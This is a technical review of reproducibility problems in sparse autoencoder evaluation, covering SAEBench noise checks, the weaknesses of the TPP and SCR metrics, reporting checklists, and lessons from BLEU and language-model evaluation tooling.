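| SCR, *N* = 500 | 0.302 | 0.344 | −0.042 | 0.037 | 0.112 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.820 | 0.828 | −0.008 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

The gaps for sparse probing with five latents, SCR with 500 latents and autointerpretability are not well within one standard deviation, although Chanin describes every gap that way. But one standard deviation is too strict a limit, since about four in ten gaps would exceed it even without drift. All nine gaps are below the surprising level, though the autointerpretability gap is only just below it. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the two pipelines agree, though not for the reason Chanin gives.

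This agreement is stronger evidence for some scores than for others. For sparse probing, it rules out a shift of more than about two points. For TPP with ten latents, only a gap above 0.046, nearly twice the published score, would stand out, so the check could miss almost any fault. The check also can't detect mistakes that both pipelines share, which is probably most of them, since both ran SAEBench code. It could also miss a fault that affects only some SAE designs, because it used one JumpReLU SAE.

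The comparison omits sae-probes, RAVEL and every reconstruction and loss score. Chanin had to patch RAVEL's code because a newer version of the library that runs the language model returned its results in a different form, which crashed every RAVEL run. The patch may be correct, but a comparison with published scores would have been most reassuring for RAVEL.

The missing reconstruction scores matter even more, because they vary so little that even a small shift would stand out. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* does list SAEBench results for a Gemma Scope SAE with the same layer and width. The language model's loss is 2.94 without the SAE, 3.05 with it and 12.44 with the activations ablated. These losses are more useful for checking a repeat run than the loss recovered, which the page rounds to 0.99, because any increase in loss between about 0.05 and 0.14 would round to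 the same value.

The audit also happens to include scores that changed while the SAE stayed the same. For a separate experiment, Chanin scored this SAE with scaled-down settings, using fewer datasets for sparse probing and SCR, and 200 latents instead of 1,000 for autointerpretability.

| Score | Default settings | Cheaper run | Standard deviation at default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, *k* = 5 | 0.871 | 0.858 | 0.004 |
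| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.806 | 0.881 | 0.001 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.820 | 0.790 | 0.003 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.287 | 0.208 | 0.009 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.696 | 0.697 | 0.003 |

Chanin warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores. The most surprising change is in sae-probes, the most reliable score in the audit, which rose by at least 50 times its reseed noise. The list of lower-compute settings doesn't mention sae-probes, so the cause is unclear, although a smaller set of datasets seems likely. RAVEL, which isn't on the list either, barely changed.

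### The verdict on TPP and SCR

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With ten latents deleted, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. On synthetic data, TPP with ten latents had almost no rank correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE matched the known directions. For SCR, the correlation was +0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten latents, an ideal SAE built from the known directions scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

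The case against SCR is weaker when the code deletes only a few latents. A correlation of +0.65 is similar to some sparse probing results. Karvonen and colleagues base their main results on 20 latents and found similar trends from 5 to 50, so the failures at 500 don't directly affect their conclusions. However, when Chanin changed the synthetic data, the correlation for SCR with ten latents ranged from −0.10 to +0.90. Each of those tests used only five trained SAEs, but a score that depends this much on the data is hard to trust on a real language model.

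TPP and SCR detect one fault that the more reliable scores miss. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction, SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerpretability hardly changed, because they use only the encoder. RAVEL also detected the fault, and a reconstruction score would too, so this isn't a strong reason to keep TPP or SCR.

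Researchers still use them. In November 2026, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* reported both as supporting evidence and used sparse probing as the main measure of whether information stays concentrated in a few latents.

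## What papers report about their evaluations, and proposed reporting rules

Readers can allow for differences between evaluation pipelines only if papers describe their pipelines. There is little evidence on how often papers do this. One researcher has audited five papers, and two papers from 2026 propose reporting rules.

### Two surveys of published work

Noël audited papers that report how large an effect switching off a single latent has, and five qualified. Two are from Anthropic: *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024). The other three are *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2024), the paper by Gao and colleagues, and *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho and colleagues, 2026).

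Noël recorded whether each paper names the token where the ablation took place and whether it divides the effect by the size of the removed vector. The full audit also covers whether a latent has near-duplicates in the same SAE and whether its direction contributes directly to the scores of particular output tokens, since both can affect the result.

| Paper | Effect measured | Divides by size | Token | Near-duplicates | Direct effect on output |
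|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Change in output scores | Not stated | Not stated | Discussed only in general | Not stated |
| Marks and colleagues | KL divergence | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Templeton and colleagues | Effect of setting a latent to zero | Not stated | One hand-picked token | Discussed only in general | Not stated |
| Gao and colleagues | How sparse the effects are | Different kind of measure | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
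| Cho and colleagues | KL divergence or output scores | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |

Noël concludes that none of the five papers reports the token, but the table lists one for Templeton and colleagues, so it is safer to say that four of the five do not report it.

"Not stated" means only that the sections Noël reviewed don't mention something. The researchers may have done it, and Noël expects several did. Noël's own earlier draft measured every latent at its top token without saying so, because it didn't seem like a choice. The sample is also small and far from random. Noël left out papers that edit several latents at once or replace the whole activation, so the audit can't show how often SAE papers in general omit such details.

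Noël also tried to rebuild a detector for latents that respond to a single token, which is part of Cho and colleagues' method, from their description. At the same layer of the same model, the rebuilt detector found 0.41 to 0.44 times the share of such latents that they reported. Noël can't explain the gap. Even a method described in enough detail to rebuild can therefore give very different numbers.

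The other survey, an appendix by van der Ben and colleagues on SAE evaluation practices, summarises earlier findings. According to the studies it reviews, larger dictionaries and later layers tend to get lower autointerpretability scores. Showing the explaining model only the strongest examples produces concise descriptions that miss part of what a latent responds to, and a smaller scoring model lowers detection and fuzzing scores. These effects are a good reason to report the settings, but the appendix doesn't count how many papers do.

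### An informal reading of four papers

The table below is based on an informal reading of how four SAE papers describe their reconstruction and loss scores. The papers are not a representative sample. For van der Ben and colleagues, the table covers only the scores of the SAEs they trained on Apertus-8B, which are a minor part of their paper.

| | Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Karvonen and colleagues, 2025 | van der Ben and colleagues, 2026 |
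|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance formula | Not needed | In words, matching formula A | In the code, formula B | Not stated |
| Token filter | Not stated | Stated | Stated | Not stated |
| Loss baseline | Zero ablation | Not needed | Zero ablation | Not stated |
| Text and sequence length | Length only | Both | Both | Neither |
| Code version | Not stated | Not stated | Separate fixed branch | Not stated |

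Lieberum and colleagues show that a description in words can be precise enough to identify the formula. They divide the average reconstruction error by the error from always predicting the dataset mean, which can only be formula A. Their evaluation text is harder to reproduce because it comes from the distribution of Gemma 1's pretraining data, which outsiders can't sample.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues don't say which text they evaluated on, but they list the three losses used to compute every loss-recovered score, so readers can calculate delta loss themselves. The examples below are two of their Gated SAEs for layer 13 of Gemma-7B.

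| Site | L0 | Unmodified loss | Loss with SAE | Loss with zero ablation | Loss recovered | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 31.8 | 2.5426 | 2.6483 | 30.3588 | 99.6% | 0.106 |
| MLP output | 36.0 | 2.5426 | 2.5533 | 2.5878 | 76.4% | 0.011 |

The residual-stream SAE raises the loss ten times as much but has a much higher score, because zero ablation raises the loss far more in the residual stream.

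The same tables contain an error that a description of the method would not reveal. Three Gated SAEs have a negative L0 (−288.2, −91.1 and −635.1), but L0 counts active latents and cannot be negative. Each of the three had the weakest sparsity penalty used for Gated SAEs at its site, so they probably had very many active latents, and the counter may have overflowed. The error is unlikely to affect the paper's main comparison, which concerns much sparser SAEs.

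Van der Ben and colleagues report a "Rel. RMSE" and a "Loss Recovered" for three SAEs without defining either. The "Loss Recovered" column almost certainly contains a form of explained variance, because its values match one minus the square of the relative error to within 0.00002 for all three SAEs, on both training and evaluation data. For the BatchTopK SAE on evaluation data, the relative error is 0.04124, which gives 0.99830, and the reported loss recovered is 0.99829. A score based on the language model's loss would be very unlikely to follow the reconstruction error so closely. Anyone who compared this column with the loss recovered in SAEBench would be comparing two different quantities.

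Some other papers from 2026 do better. Brzozowski and Chung, Chaudhry and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues all print their variance formula. Noël doesn't print one, but does warn that explained variance can collapse if the code counts the first token.

### Noël's protocol

Noël proposes four rules for papers that measure the effect of ablating a latent.

1. Report the token at which each effect was measured, and how many tokens per latent. Noël's main experiment supports this rule, since most of the apparent disagreement between SAEs disappeared on Gemma 2 once all of them were tested on the same tokens.
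2. Divide the effect by the size of the removed vector. Without this step, latents from a trained SAE seemed to matter less than random ones, and with it they seemed to matter more. It would be safer to report both versions, because they answer different questions.
3. Drop special tokens before computing any pooled statistic, and have the code check that explained variance has the expected value. In Noël's Gemma Scope example, counting the first position turned a good score into a negative one.
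4. Report the range of results across reasonable training choices instead of a single comparison.

The evidence for the fourth rule comes from SAEs whose decoders Noël held close to their random starting directions. An SAE with a free decoder had 1.114 times the effect of the more loosely held one (95% confidence interval 0.982 to 1.270) and 1.356 times the effect of the more tightly held one (1.241 to 1.581). All other training settings were the same. A paper that included only one of these comparisons could report either no clear advantage or an advantage of about 36%, depending on which one it included.

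With the first rule, readers can tell whether two results are comparable. If two papers name different tokens for matching latents, someone still has to measure both latents again at a common token before comparing the results.

The check in the third rule works only with some formulas. Under formula B, a badly reconstructed first token barely changes the score, so an evaluator could pass the check with the token still included.

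Noël adds four lesser recommendations:

- **Near-duplicates:** Report how similar each latent is to its nearest neighbour. If two latents are almost identical, ablating one leaves the other to represent the concept, so the measured effect should be smaller. But in a Gemma Scope SAE, latents with closer neighbours had slightly larger effects (a rank correlation of 0.22), so this explanation is incomplete at best.
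- **Direct effect on output:** Report how strongly each latent's direction feeds into the output scores. In Gemma Scope, this had a rank correlation of 0.375 with the measured effect. The most powerful latent that Noël found writes the letter "k" and has 12 times the effect of the runner-up.
- **Sampling:** State how the latents were chosen. Latents with a trivially direct effect are roughly the top 20 of 16,384, so a sample of a few hundred will usually miss nearly all of them.
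- **Second measure:** Also report how often ablation changes the model's top prediction. Direct effect on the output had a correlation of only 0.10 with this rate, compared with 0.33 for the size of the effect. Part of the difference may be noise, because ablation changed the top prediction in only 2% to 11% of cases.

### The checklist and the Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues wrote a Minimum Reporting Checklist for autointerpretability scores. They based its five fields on their experiments. In those experiments, an intraclass correlation (ICC) near 1 means that a latent keeps its score when one setting changes.

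| Field | What to report | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Name, size and subject matter | ICC of at most 0.41 across text collections |
| Sampling | Number of examples and how they were picked | Scores depend on which examples the explaining model sees |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation | ICC of at most 0.35 across draws |
| Explaining model | Name and version | ICC between 0.13 and 0.85 for two models |
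| Stability | ICC, overlap of the top latents, or both | Similar explanations can get very different scores |

The checklist has no field for the scoring model, although the appendix cites evidence that it matters. It also has no field for the length of the text excerpts, although shorter excerpts raised simulation scores in Chen's experiment.

The Stability Check is a test to run before comparing scores. A researcher repeats the evaluation several times while changing one factor, by default the draw of examples, and calculates two numbers. The ICC should be at least 0.5. The overlap between the *k* best-scoring latents in different runs should be at least twice what chance would produce. Van der Ben and colleagues measure this overlap by dividing the number of latents in both lists by the number in either. For *N* latents, they take the value expected by chance to be

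$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N - k}$$

With the 239 latents in the Pythia experiment and *k* = 10, the overlap expected by chance is 10/468, or 0.021. Two top-ten lists that share one latent have an overlap of 1/19, or 0.053, which is 2.5 times chance. An SAE evaluation can therefore pass this part of the test even if its top-ten lists share less than one latent on average.

The ICC threshold is much harder to reach. None of the four scores passes it in their own Pythia experiment on draws.

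| Score | ICC | Overlap ÷ chance, top 10 | Overlap ÷ chance, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 2.09 | 1.76 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 6.19 | 3.80 |
| Purity | −0.01 | 1.68 | 1.35 |

Detection passes the overlap test for the top ten latents but fails it for the top twenty, so the outcome can depend on *k*, the number of top latents used. Fuzzing does best on both measures, although van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. They say that passing is necessary but doesn't prove that a score is valid.

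The check is most useful for choosing individual latents, for example to steer a model. It is less useful for comparing SAE designs by their average scores, because much of the noise in individual latents cancels out in an average. A more direct test for that comparison is to repeat the whole evaluation and measure how much the average moves, as Chanin did.

### Would the rules have exposed known faults?

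Neither set of rules requires papers to report the variance formula or the commit (the exact version of the evaluation code). The table shows which known problems each set would have revealed, and whether access to the right version of the code would have helped.

| Problem | Noël's protocol | Checklist and Stability Check | Code version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim's missing mean subtraction | No | No | Yes |
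| Comparison of formula A with formula B | No | No | Yes |
| Counting the BOS token | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zero ablation compared with mean ablation | No | No | Yes |
| Different defaults in SAELens | No | No | Only with the command and settings used |
| Ablating matching latents at different tokens | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explaining latents from different texts or examples | No | Yes | Partly |
| Short excerpts that raise simulation scores | No | No | Yes |
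| Fuzzing tests that give away the answer | No | No | Yes |
| Noël's out-of-date result files | No | No | No |

The two sets of rules do badly here mostly because Noël wrote one for ablation effects and van der Ben and colleagues wrote the other for autointerpretability, while half of the problems in the table concern reconstruction or loss scores. A paper that follows either set may still report explained variance that can't be compared with other papers' results.

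"Yes" in the last column means only that a reader could find the problem. Engels and Heimersheim caught the errors in the K-means comparison only because Engels tried to reproduce the result. A printed formula is much quicker to check, and it helps even when the code isn't public. But it wouldn't have exposed the missing mean subtraction if Heimersheim had printed the intended formula instead of the one in the code. Papers should therefore give the formula, the code version, and the settings used.

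### Cost, care and old results

Most of these rules add only a sentence or two to a paper, but a few require extra experiments. Van der Ben and colleagues needed 5,970 calls to a language model and about six hours for five draws on Pythia, which is manageable for most teams. Noël's rule about training choices is practical only for small SAEs. Noël could train six of them in about four hours on a consumer graphics card, but the Gemma Scope collection by Lieberum and colleagues took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Retraining such a collection several times to report a range would be unreasonable.

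A more serious objection is that authors can fill in a checklist without much care. The paper that proposes the Minimum Reporting Checklist is an example. It includes the reproducibility checklist required by NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but still contains the template's instruction to delete the introductory block. Van der Ben and colleagues answer on that checklist that they disclose everything needed to reproduce their main results. But they identify their explaining model only as "Gemini Flash", with a citation to the Gemini 1.5 report, although the version is an item on their own checklist.

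Reporting rules that ask for a number are harder to satisfy carelessly. For example, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a loss of 2.5426 for the unmodified Gemma-7B. The paper doesn't name the evaluation text, but someone repeating the evaluation can run the model on a candidate text and compare the loss. A clear mismatch would show that the text, the sequence length or the token filter is different.

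Better reporting also does little to make existing scores comparable. Readers can convert a few of them using published numbers, but for most older results, the SAEs must be scored again, which is possible only if their developers released the weights.

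## Shared benchmarks and versioned metrics

If everyone scored SAEs with the same code and settings, most of the differences between evaluation pipelines would disappear, including those authors forget to report. SAEBench is the closest thing the field has to shared evaluation code. But scores stay comparable only if the code stays the same, and SAEBench relies on other teams' software, which keeps changing.

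### What SAEBench fixes

Karvonen and colleagues released evaluations along with SAEs to compare against. They trained seven designs at three dictionary sizes and six levels of sparsity, on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, which makes 252 SAEs if every combination is included. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so someone who trains a new design on that text can be fairly confident that a difference in scores comes from the design.

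Each evaluation has a file of default settings, and the results for the released SAEs are public. According to *SAE Bench*, the code can score any SAE that provides an encoding function, a decoding function and a few settings. Researchers with an unusual design therefore don't have to write their own evaluation.

Explained variance is less standardized. The paper gives an equation for loss recovered, but in their blog post Karvonen and colleagues describe explained variance only as how much of the data's variability the model captures. Several of the competing formulas fit that description, so a reader has to check the code to see which one was used.

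*ViSAEBench*, by Gohil, Sheng and Feng, reports that until recently researchers had no standard protocol for comparing SAEs on image models. They trained 60 SAEs on five models, using the same images throughout, and released the SAEs with an evaluation library. The choice of image model explained more than 60% of the variance in five of their seven scores, and SAE settings were the largest factor only for reconstruction error. A benchmark that fixed the code but let each team choose its own image model would therefore often measure differences between the image models instead of the SAEs.

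### How later papers use it

The safest way to use a shared benchmark is to rerun it on both old and new SAEs. Chanin did this in the noise study, so every score there came from the same pipeline, regardless of what code the SAEs' developers had used.

Some researchers use the published results instead. *CE-Bench* (2025) proposes a new interpretability score and checks it against SAEBench's interpretability scores for 48 released SAEs. Reusing published scores saves a lot of computation, but any fault in them would affect the check.

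It isn't always clear which approach a paper took. Brzozowski and Chung compare their SAEs with the ones the SAEBench team released, but they don't state whether they rescored those SAEs or copied the published results. They also trained their own standard SAEs as a baseline, and that comparison doesn't depend on anyone else's scores.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a paper about coding agents that carry out research, sets unusually strict rules for versions. Its instructions specify the exact commit of SAEBench and require the agents to pin the version of the language model and tokenizer. If a model, text collection or evaluation is unavailable, the agents must stop and report the problem instead of quietly substituting another.

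Even so, the resulting scores wouldn't all be comparable with the published ones, because the instructions specify the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, whereas SAEBench's own SAEs use the base version. The commit determines which version of the evaluation code is used, but readers still have to check which language model was used.

### When the software underneath changes

*SAEBench* offers two installations besides the frozen branch for reproducing the paper. The recommended one uses the current code with library versions that the developers have tested. The simpler one is a single command that installs whatever library versions are current, and these may conflict. Two people who both report using *SAEBench* could therefore have run quite different software.

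A small change in the transformers library caused the RAVEL crash that Chanin had to patch. The new version returned a layer's output directly instead of wrapping it in a tuple, a kind of list. The crash was relatively harmless because a run that crashes produces no score to publish. A library update that slightly changed the activations could alter scores without any error message.

The frozen branch prevents such changes in the libraries, but not in models hosted elsewhere. SAEBench's autointerpretability score uses GPT-4o mini as a judge, which runs on OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI changes or withdraws the model, researchers can't reproduce the old scores exactly, even with identical code. A judge model with downloadable weights would avoid this problem, though switching to one would also change the scores.

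A frozen branch also becomes less useful over time. It can score a new SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, but its old libraries may not be able to load newer language models.

### Translation scores

Machine translation had the same problem years earlier. Its usual metric, BLEU, scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference translation. The score depends on how the code splits the reference into words, and for a long time each team did this differently.

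In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the output of one translation system under several common schemes. For German to English, the score ranged from 31.2 to 33.0. Across twelve language pairs, the average range was about one point, and Post notes that many papers report smaller gains than this. Four of the seven influential papers that Post checked didn't make clear which scheme they used.

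Post's solution was SacreBLEU, a program that prints each score with a signature, a string of short codes such as `c.mixed` for case-sensitive scoring and `tok.13a` for the word-splitting scheme. Other codes record the language pair, the number of references, how the program handled word sequences with no matches, the test set and the program's version number. The program also downloads the reference translations and splits them into words itself. This matters at least as much as the signature, because it removes users' reason to process the references themselves.

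Researchers were slow to adopt SacreBLEU at first. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers published from 2010 to 2020 and found that the use of SacreBLEU had grown since 2018 but was still far from universal. Nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from earlier work, and some of these papers didn't use SacreBLEU.

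General-purpose libraries have since added the metric, but not always the signature that was supposed to be reported with it. TorchMetrics' *Sacre BLEU Score* documents a function that offers five word-splitting options but returns a number without a signature. The number in the example, 0.7598, is on a scale of 0 to 1.

Post took the idea of a shared program from research on parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure. Parsing researchers had to settle similar questions, such as whether to count punctuation. They adopted one program, `evalb`, with a file that records the answer to each question, and Post credits it with keeping scores comparable for almost thirty years.

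### Language-model tests and image scores

The research group EleutherAI maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for testing language models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe what they learned from developing it in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They cite a comparison in which three implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, gave the same models widely different scores and ranked them differently.

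Their own experiment shows how large such an effect can be. They gave five models the same ARC Challenge science questions in two formats. In the cloze format, the code checks which answer text is most likely according to the model. In the other format, the prompt lists all the answers with letters, and the model chooses a letter.

| Model | Cloze format | Lettered answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
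| Falcon 7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral 7B leads Llama 2 7B by 7 points in one format and by 30 in the other. No fixed conversion could correct for this, because changing the format raises some models' scores and lowers others'.

The harness gives each test its own version number. Its developers, Biderman and colleagues, say that citing the test and the program version has become a de facto reporting standard among users, though they give no count of papers. Their account suggests that researchers adopt a standard more readily when it also saves them work, as the harness does by sparing them from writing code for dozens of tests.

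Biderman's team also had to choose a default version of each test. They use the procedure that most language model developers agree on, if there is one, and otherwise the official code. For explained variance, this rule could select the formula with the weaker case. SAE developers use several formulas, so the choice would fall to the official code, and Heimersheim found formula B, the per-token average, in SAEBench's code.

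Image generation provides a third precedent. Researchers usually score image generators with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated and real images after a neural network has processed both. The images first have to be resized to fit the network. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu showed in 2022 that common software libraries resize images differently, which changes the score. They released a program that standardizes the step. Few people would think of resizing as part of the metric, and the same is true of scaling activations for an SAE.

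### A signature for every score

SAE evaluation code could print a signature in the same way. The following one is an illustration for an explained-variance score, and no library currently produces it:

`EV.v2+f.pooled+m.gemma-2-2b+l.12.resid+d.openwebtext+len.128+n.3200+bos.yes+skip.bos.eos.pad+x.raw+lib.1.4.0`

| Part | Meaning | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| `EV.v2` | Second version of the metric | Comparing scores from before and after a change of definition |
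| `f.pooled` | Formula A, total error over total variance | Comparing formula A with formula B |
| `m.gemma-2-2b`, `l.12.resid` | Language model, layer and site | Mixing up base and instruction-tuned models |
| `d.openwebtext`, `len.128`, `n.3200` | Text, tokens per sequence, number of sequences | Comparing scores from short and long sequences |
| `bos.yes`, `skip.bos.eos.pad` | BOS token added, special tokens not counted | Counting the BOS token in only one of two scores |
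| `x.raw` | Activations not rescaled | Scaling the activations twice |
| `lib.1.4.0` | Version of the evaluation library | Relying on a version with a known bug |

The code should write the signature from the settings it used. If authors typed it by hand, they could fill it in as carelessly as a checklist. Other scores need other fields, such as the baseline for loss recovered. For SCR, the signature should include the batch size used to train the classifier, because Chanin found that raising it from 16 to 64 clearly weakened the score's correlation with the true quality of synthetic SAEs.

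A signature can't record what happened before the scoring code started. Marie and colleagues processed the output of one Chinese-to-English system and the reference translations in various common ways, then scored each version with SacreBLEU and got results from 36.6 to 39.5. Similarly, a user could rescale activations before passing them to the scorer, which would still print `x.raw`. The evaluation code should therefore load the text, run the language model and collect the activations itself, and let the user supply only the SAE.

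A signature also describes what the code is meant to do, so it can be wrong if the code has a bug. The clustering code in which Heimersheim forgot to subtract the mean might well have printed `f.pooled` anyway. The signature ends with a version number so that, once someone finds such a bug, readers can tell which published scores it affected.

### Frozen versions and rescoring

When developers improve a metric, they can keep the old version under its old name and add the new one beside it. SAEBench did this with its second version of sparse probing. For explained variance, this would take almost no extra computation, since formulas A and B use the same reconstruction errors.

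Suppose an old paper reports an explained variance of 0.80 under version 1 of the metric, which uses formula B. A new SAE scores 0.82 under version 1 and 0.90 under version 2, which uses formula A. If the new paper reported only the 0.90, the SAE would seem to improve on the old result by ten points. Reporting both scores shows that the improvement is two points under the old definition, and lets later papers start using the new one.

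A version number for each metric is more informative than one for the whole library. Libraries such as SAELens change often, and most releases probably leave any given score unchanged. If developers raised a metric's version number only when its results could change, readers would know which releases could affect its scores.

Rescoring old SAEs under the new definition is harder, because someone has to run them again. *SAE Bench* lists how long its evaluations take for one SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, measured on a consumer graphics card.

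| Evaluation | Minutes per SAE | One-time setup, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| L0, loss recovered and related scores | 9 | 0 |
| Autointerpretability | 9 | 0 |
| Absorption | 26 | 33 |
| RAVEL | 45 | 45 |
| All nine evaluations | 115 | 177 |

At this rate, rescoring the 126 SAEs that the SAEBench team trained on Gemma would take about 19 hours for the basic scores and ten days for the whole suite. It would probably take somewhat longer, because a third of them are larger. One team could do this once and publish the results for everyone.

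Future papers could make some of this work unnecessary by saving results for each question or token. The evaluation harness can save a model's output for every question, so researchers can rescore it later without running the model. For an SAE, the code could save each token's squared error and its squared distance from the mean. With SAEBench's 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens, that is about 820,000 numbers, or 3 megabytes. Anyone could then calculate formula A or formula B without the SAE or the language model.

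### A test on a reference SAE

Programmers use regression tests to find out whether a change to their code has altered its results. For SAE scores, the developers would choose one public SAE, store its score and check that new versions of the code still reproduce it. The following test is an illustration with made-up names and numbers:

```python
def test_explained_variance():
    sae = load_sae("reference-sae", revision="a1b2c3")
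    score = explained_variance(sae, REFERENCE_TOKENS, version=2)
    assert abs(score - 0.8512) < 0.0005
```

The text is fixed and the calculation is deterministic, so the tolerance only has to allow for rounding differences between machines. Heimersheim's missing mean subtraction changed explained variance by at least 0.028, more than 50 times this tolerance. If the test fails, the developers can undo the change or raise the metric's version number and publish a new reference score.

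Scores that involve chance need a wider tolerance. The averages that Chanin reports for the smaller Gemma Scope SAE could serve as reference scores, with a tolerance of about three standard deviations for a single new run. For sparse probing with five latents, this gives a tolerance of 0.012 on a score of 0.871, which is narrow enough to be useful. For TPP with ten latents, the tolerance is 0.045 and the reference score is 0.037, so code that always returned zero would pass.

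False alarms are also a problem. If each of nine independent scores had a 5% chance of failing, at least one would fail about 37% of the time even if nothing had changed. Repeating any failed test a few times would identify most of these false alarms. Fixing the random seed would allow a narrower tolerance, but then a harmless edit that changed the order of the random numbers, like the one that affected Noël's confidence intervals, could cause a failure.

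The set of reference SAEs should include several designs. Testing L0 only on a TopK SAE, for instance, would miss a change in token filtering that affects only other designs.

A regression test doesn't show whether the original score was right. To check that, developers need examples whose answers they can work out by hand. In the earlier four-token example, the first SAE's explained variance under formula A must be 0.885. Code that omits the mean subtraction would fail this test if the example's mean is not zero.

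SAEBench has two sets of tests. The smaller tests run automatically whenever someone proposes a change to the code, and the developers recommend running the larger, more demanding ones by hand before major changes. But when another library changes, SAEBench's own code stays the same, so nothing prompts anyone to run the larger tests. It would be better to run them on a schedule as well, or to have users score the reference SAE before their own, which would take about nine minutes for the basic scores.

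### Poor metrics, shared bugs and missing weights

A standard can keep a poor metric in use. In the survey by Marie and colleagues, 98.8% of the translation papers used BLEU, and 74.3% used it without any other metric or human evaluation. During the decade the survey covers, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they considered better, but 89% of these never appeared in another surveyed paper. Marie and colleagues suspect that authors stay with BLEU partly to keep their results comparable with earlier work.

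TPP and SCR could stay in use in the same way despite the evidence against them. Brzozowski and Chung use SCR to test whether latents are useful beyond reconstruction, and that choice is easy to defend because SCR is part of the standard suite.

But developers can freeze a metric without recommending it. The SAEBench developers could keep TPP and SCR available for comparisons with old papers, remove them from the default run and print a warning when someone uses them. SacreBLEU also calculates chrF, which agrees better with human judgments, but the history of BLEU suggests that offering a better alternative is not enough. Changing the default would probably have more effect, because many users never change the default settings.

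A fixed benchmark also encourages developers to optimize for it. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers trained language models to match the format of a popular leaderboard, including the separator tokens used in particular versions of the harness. SAE developers could similarly tune their designs to SAEBench's texts and settings, perhaps unintentionally. To guard against this, *The Agentic Scientist* uses separate documents for the search for a better SAE and for the final evaluation.

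Shared code also spreads its bugs to everyone who uses it. Heimersheim found formula B in both SAELens and SAEBench, so checking one against the other would not have revealed the bug. But a shared bug is much easier to find than separate bugs in many private pipelines, and a single correction then reaches every user. It also often affects all the SAEs in a comparison in a similar way.

The best protection is a second implementation written independently of the first. It doesn't have to be widely used, as long as someone occasionally runs both on the reference SAEs. This kind of comparison revealed the differences between the three MMLU implementations.

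Rescoring an SAE requires its weights and activations from the language model it was trained on. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on GPT-4, which OpenAI has not released, so outsiders can't produce the activations needed to test it. Language-model research has the same limitation. Biderman and colleagues note that the developers of the first Llama model had to copy scores for PaLM and Chinchilla from the original reports because neither model was public. When an SAE is trained on an unreleased model, its developers would have to run the shared code themselves and publish the signature and the per-token errors. Readers could then recalculate the explained variance, but they would have to trust the published errors.
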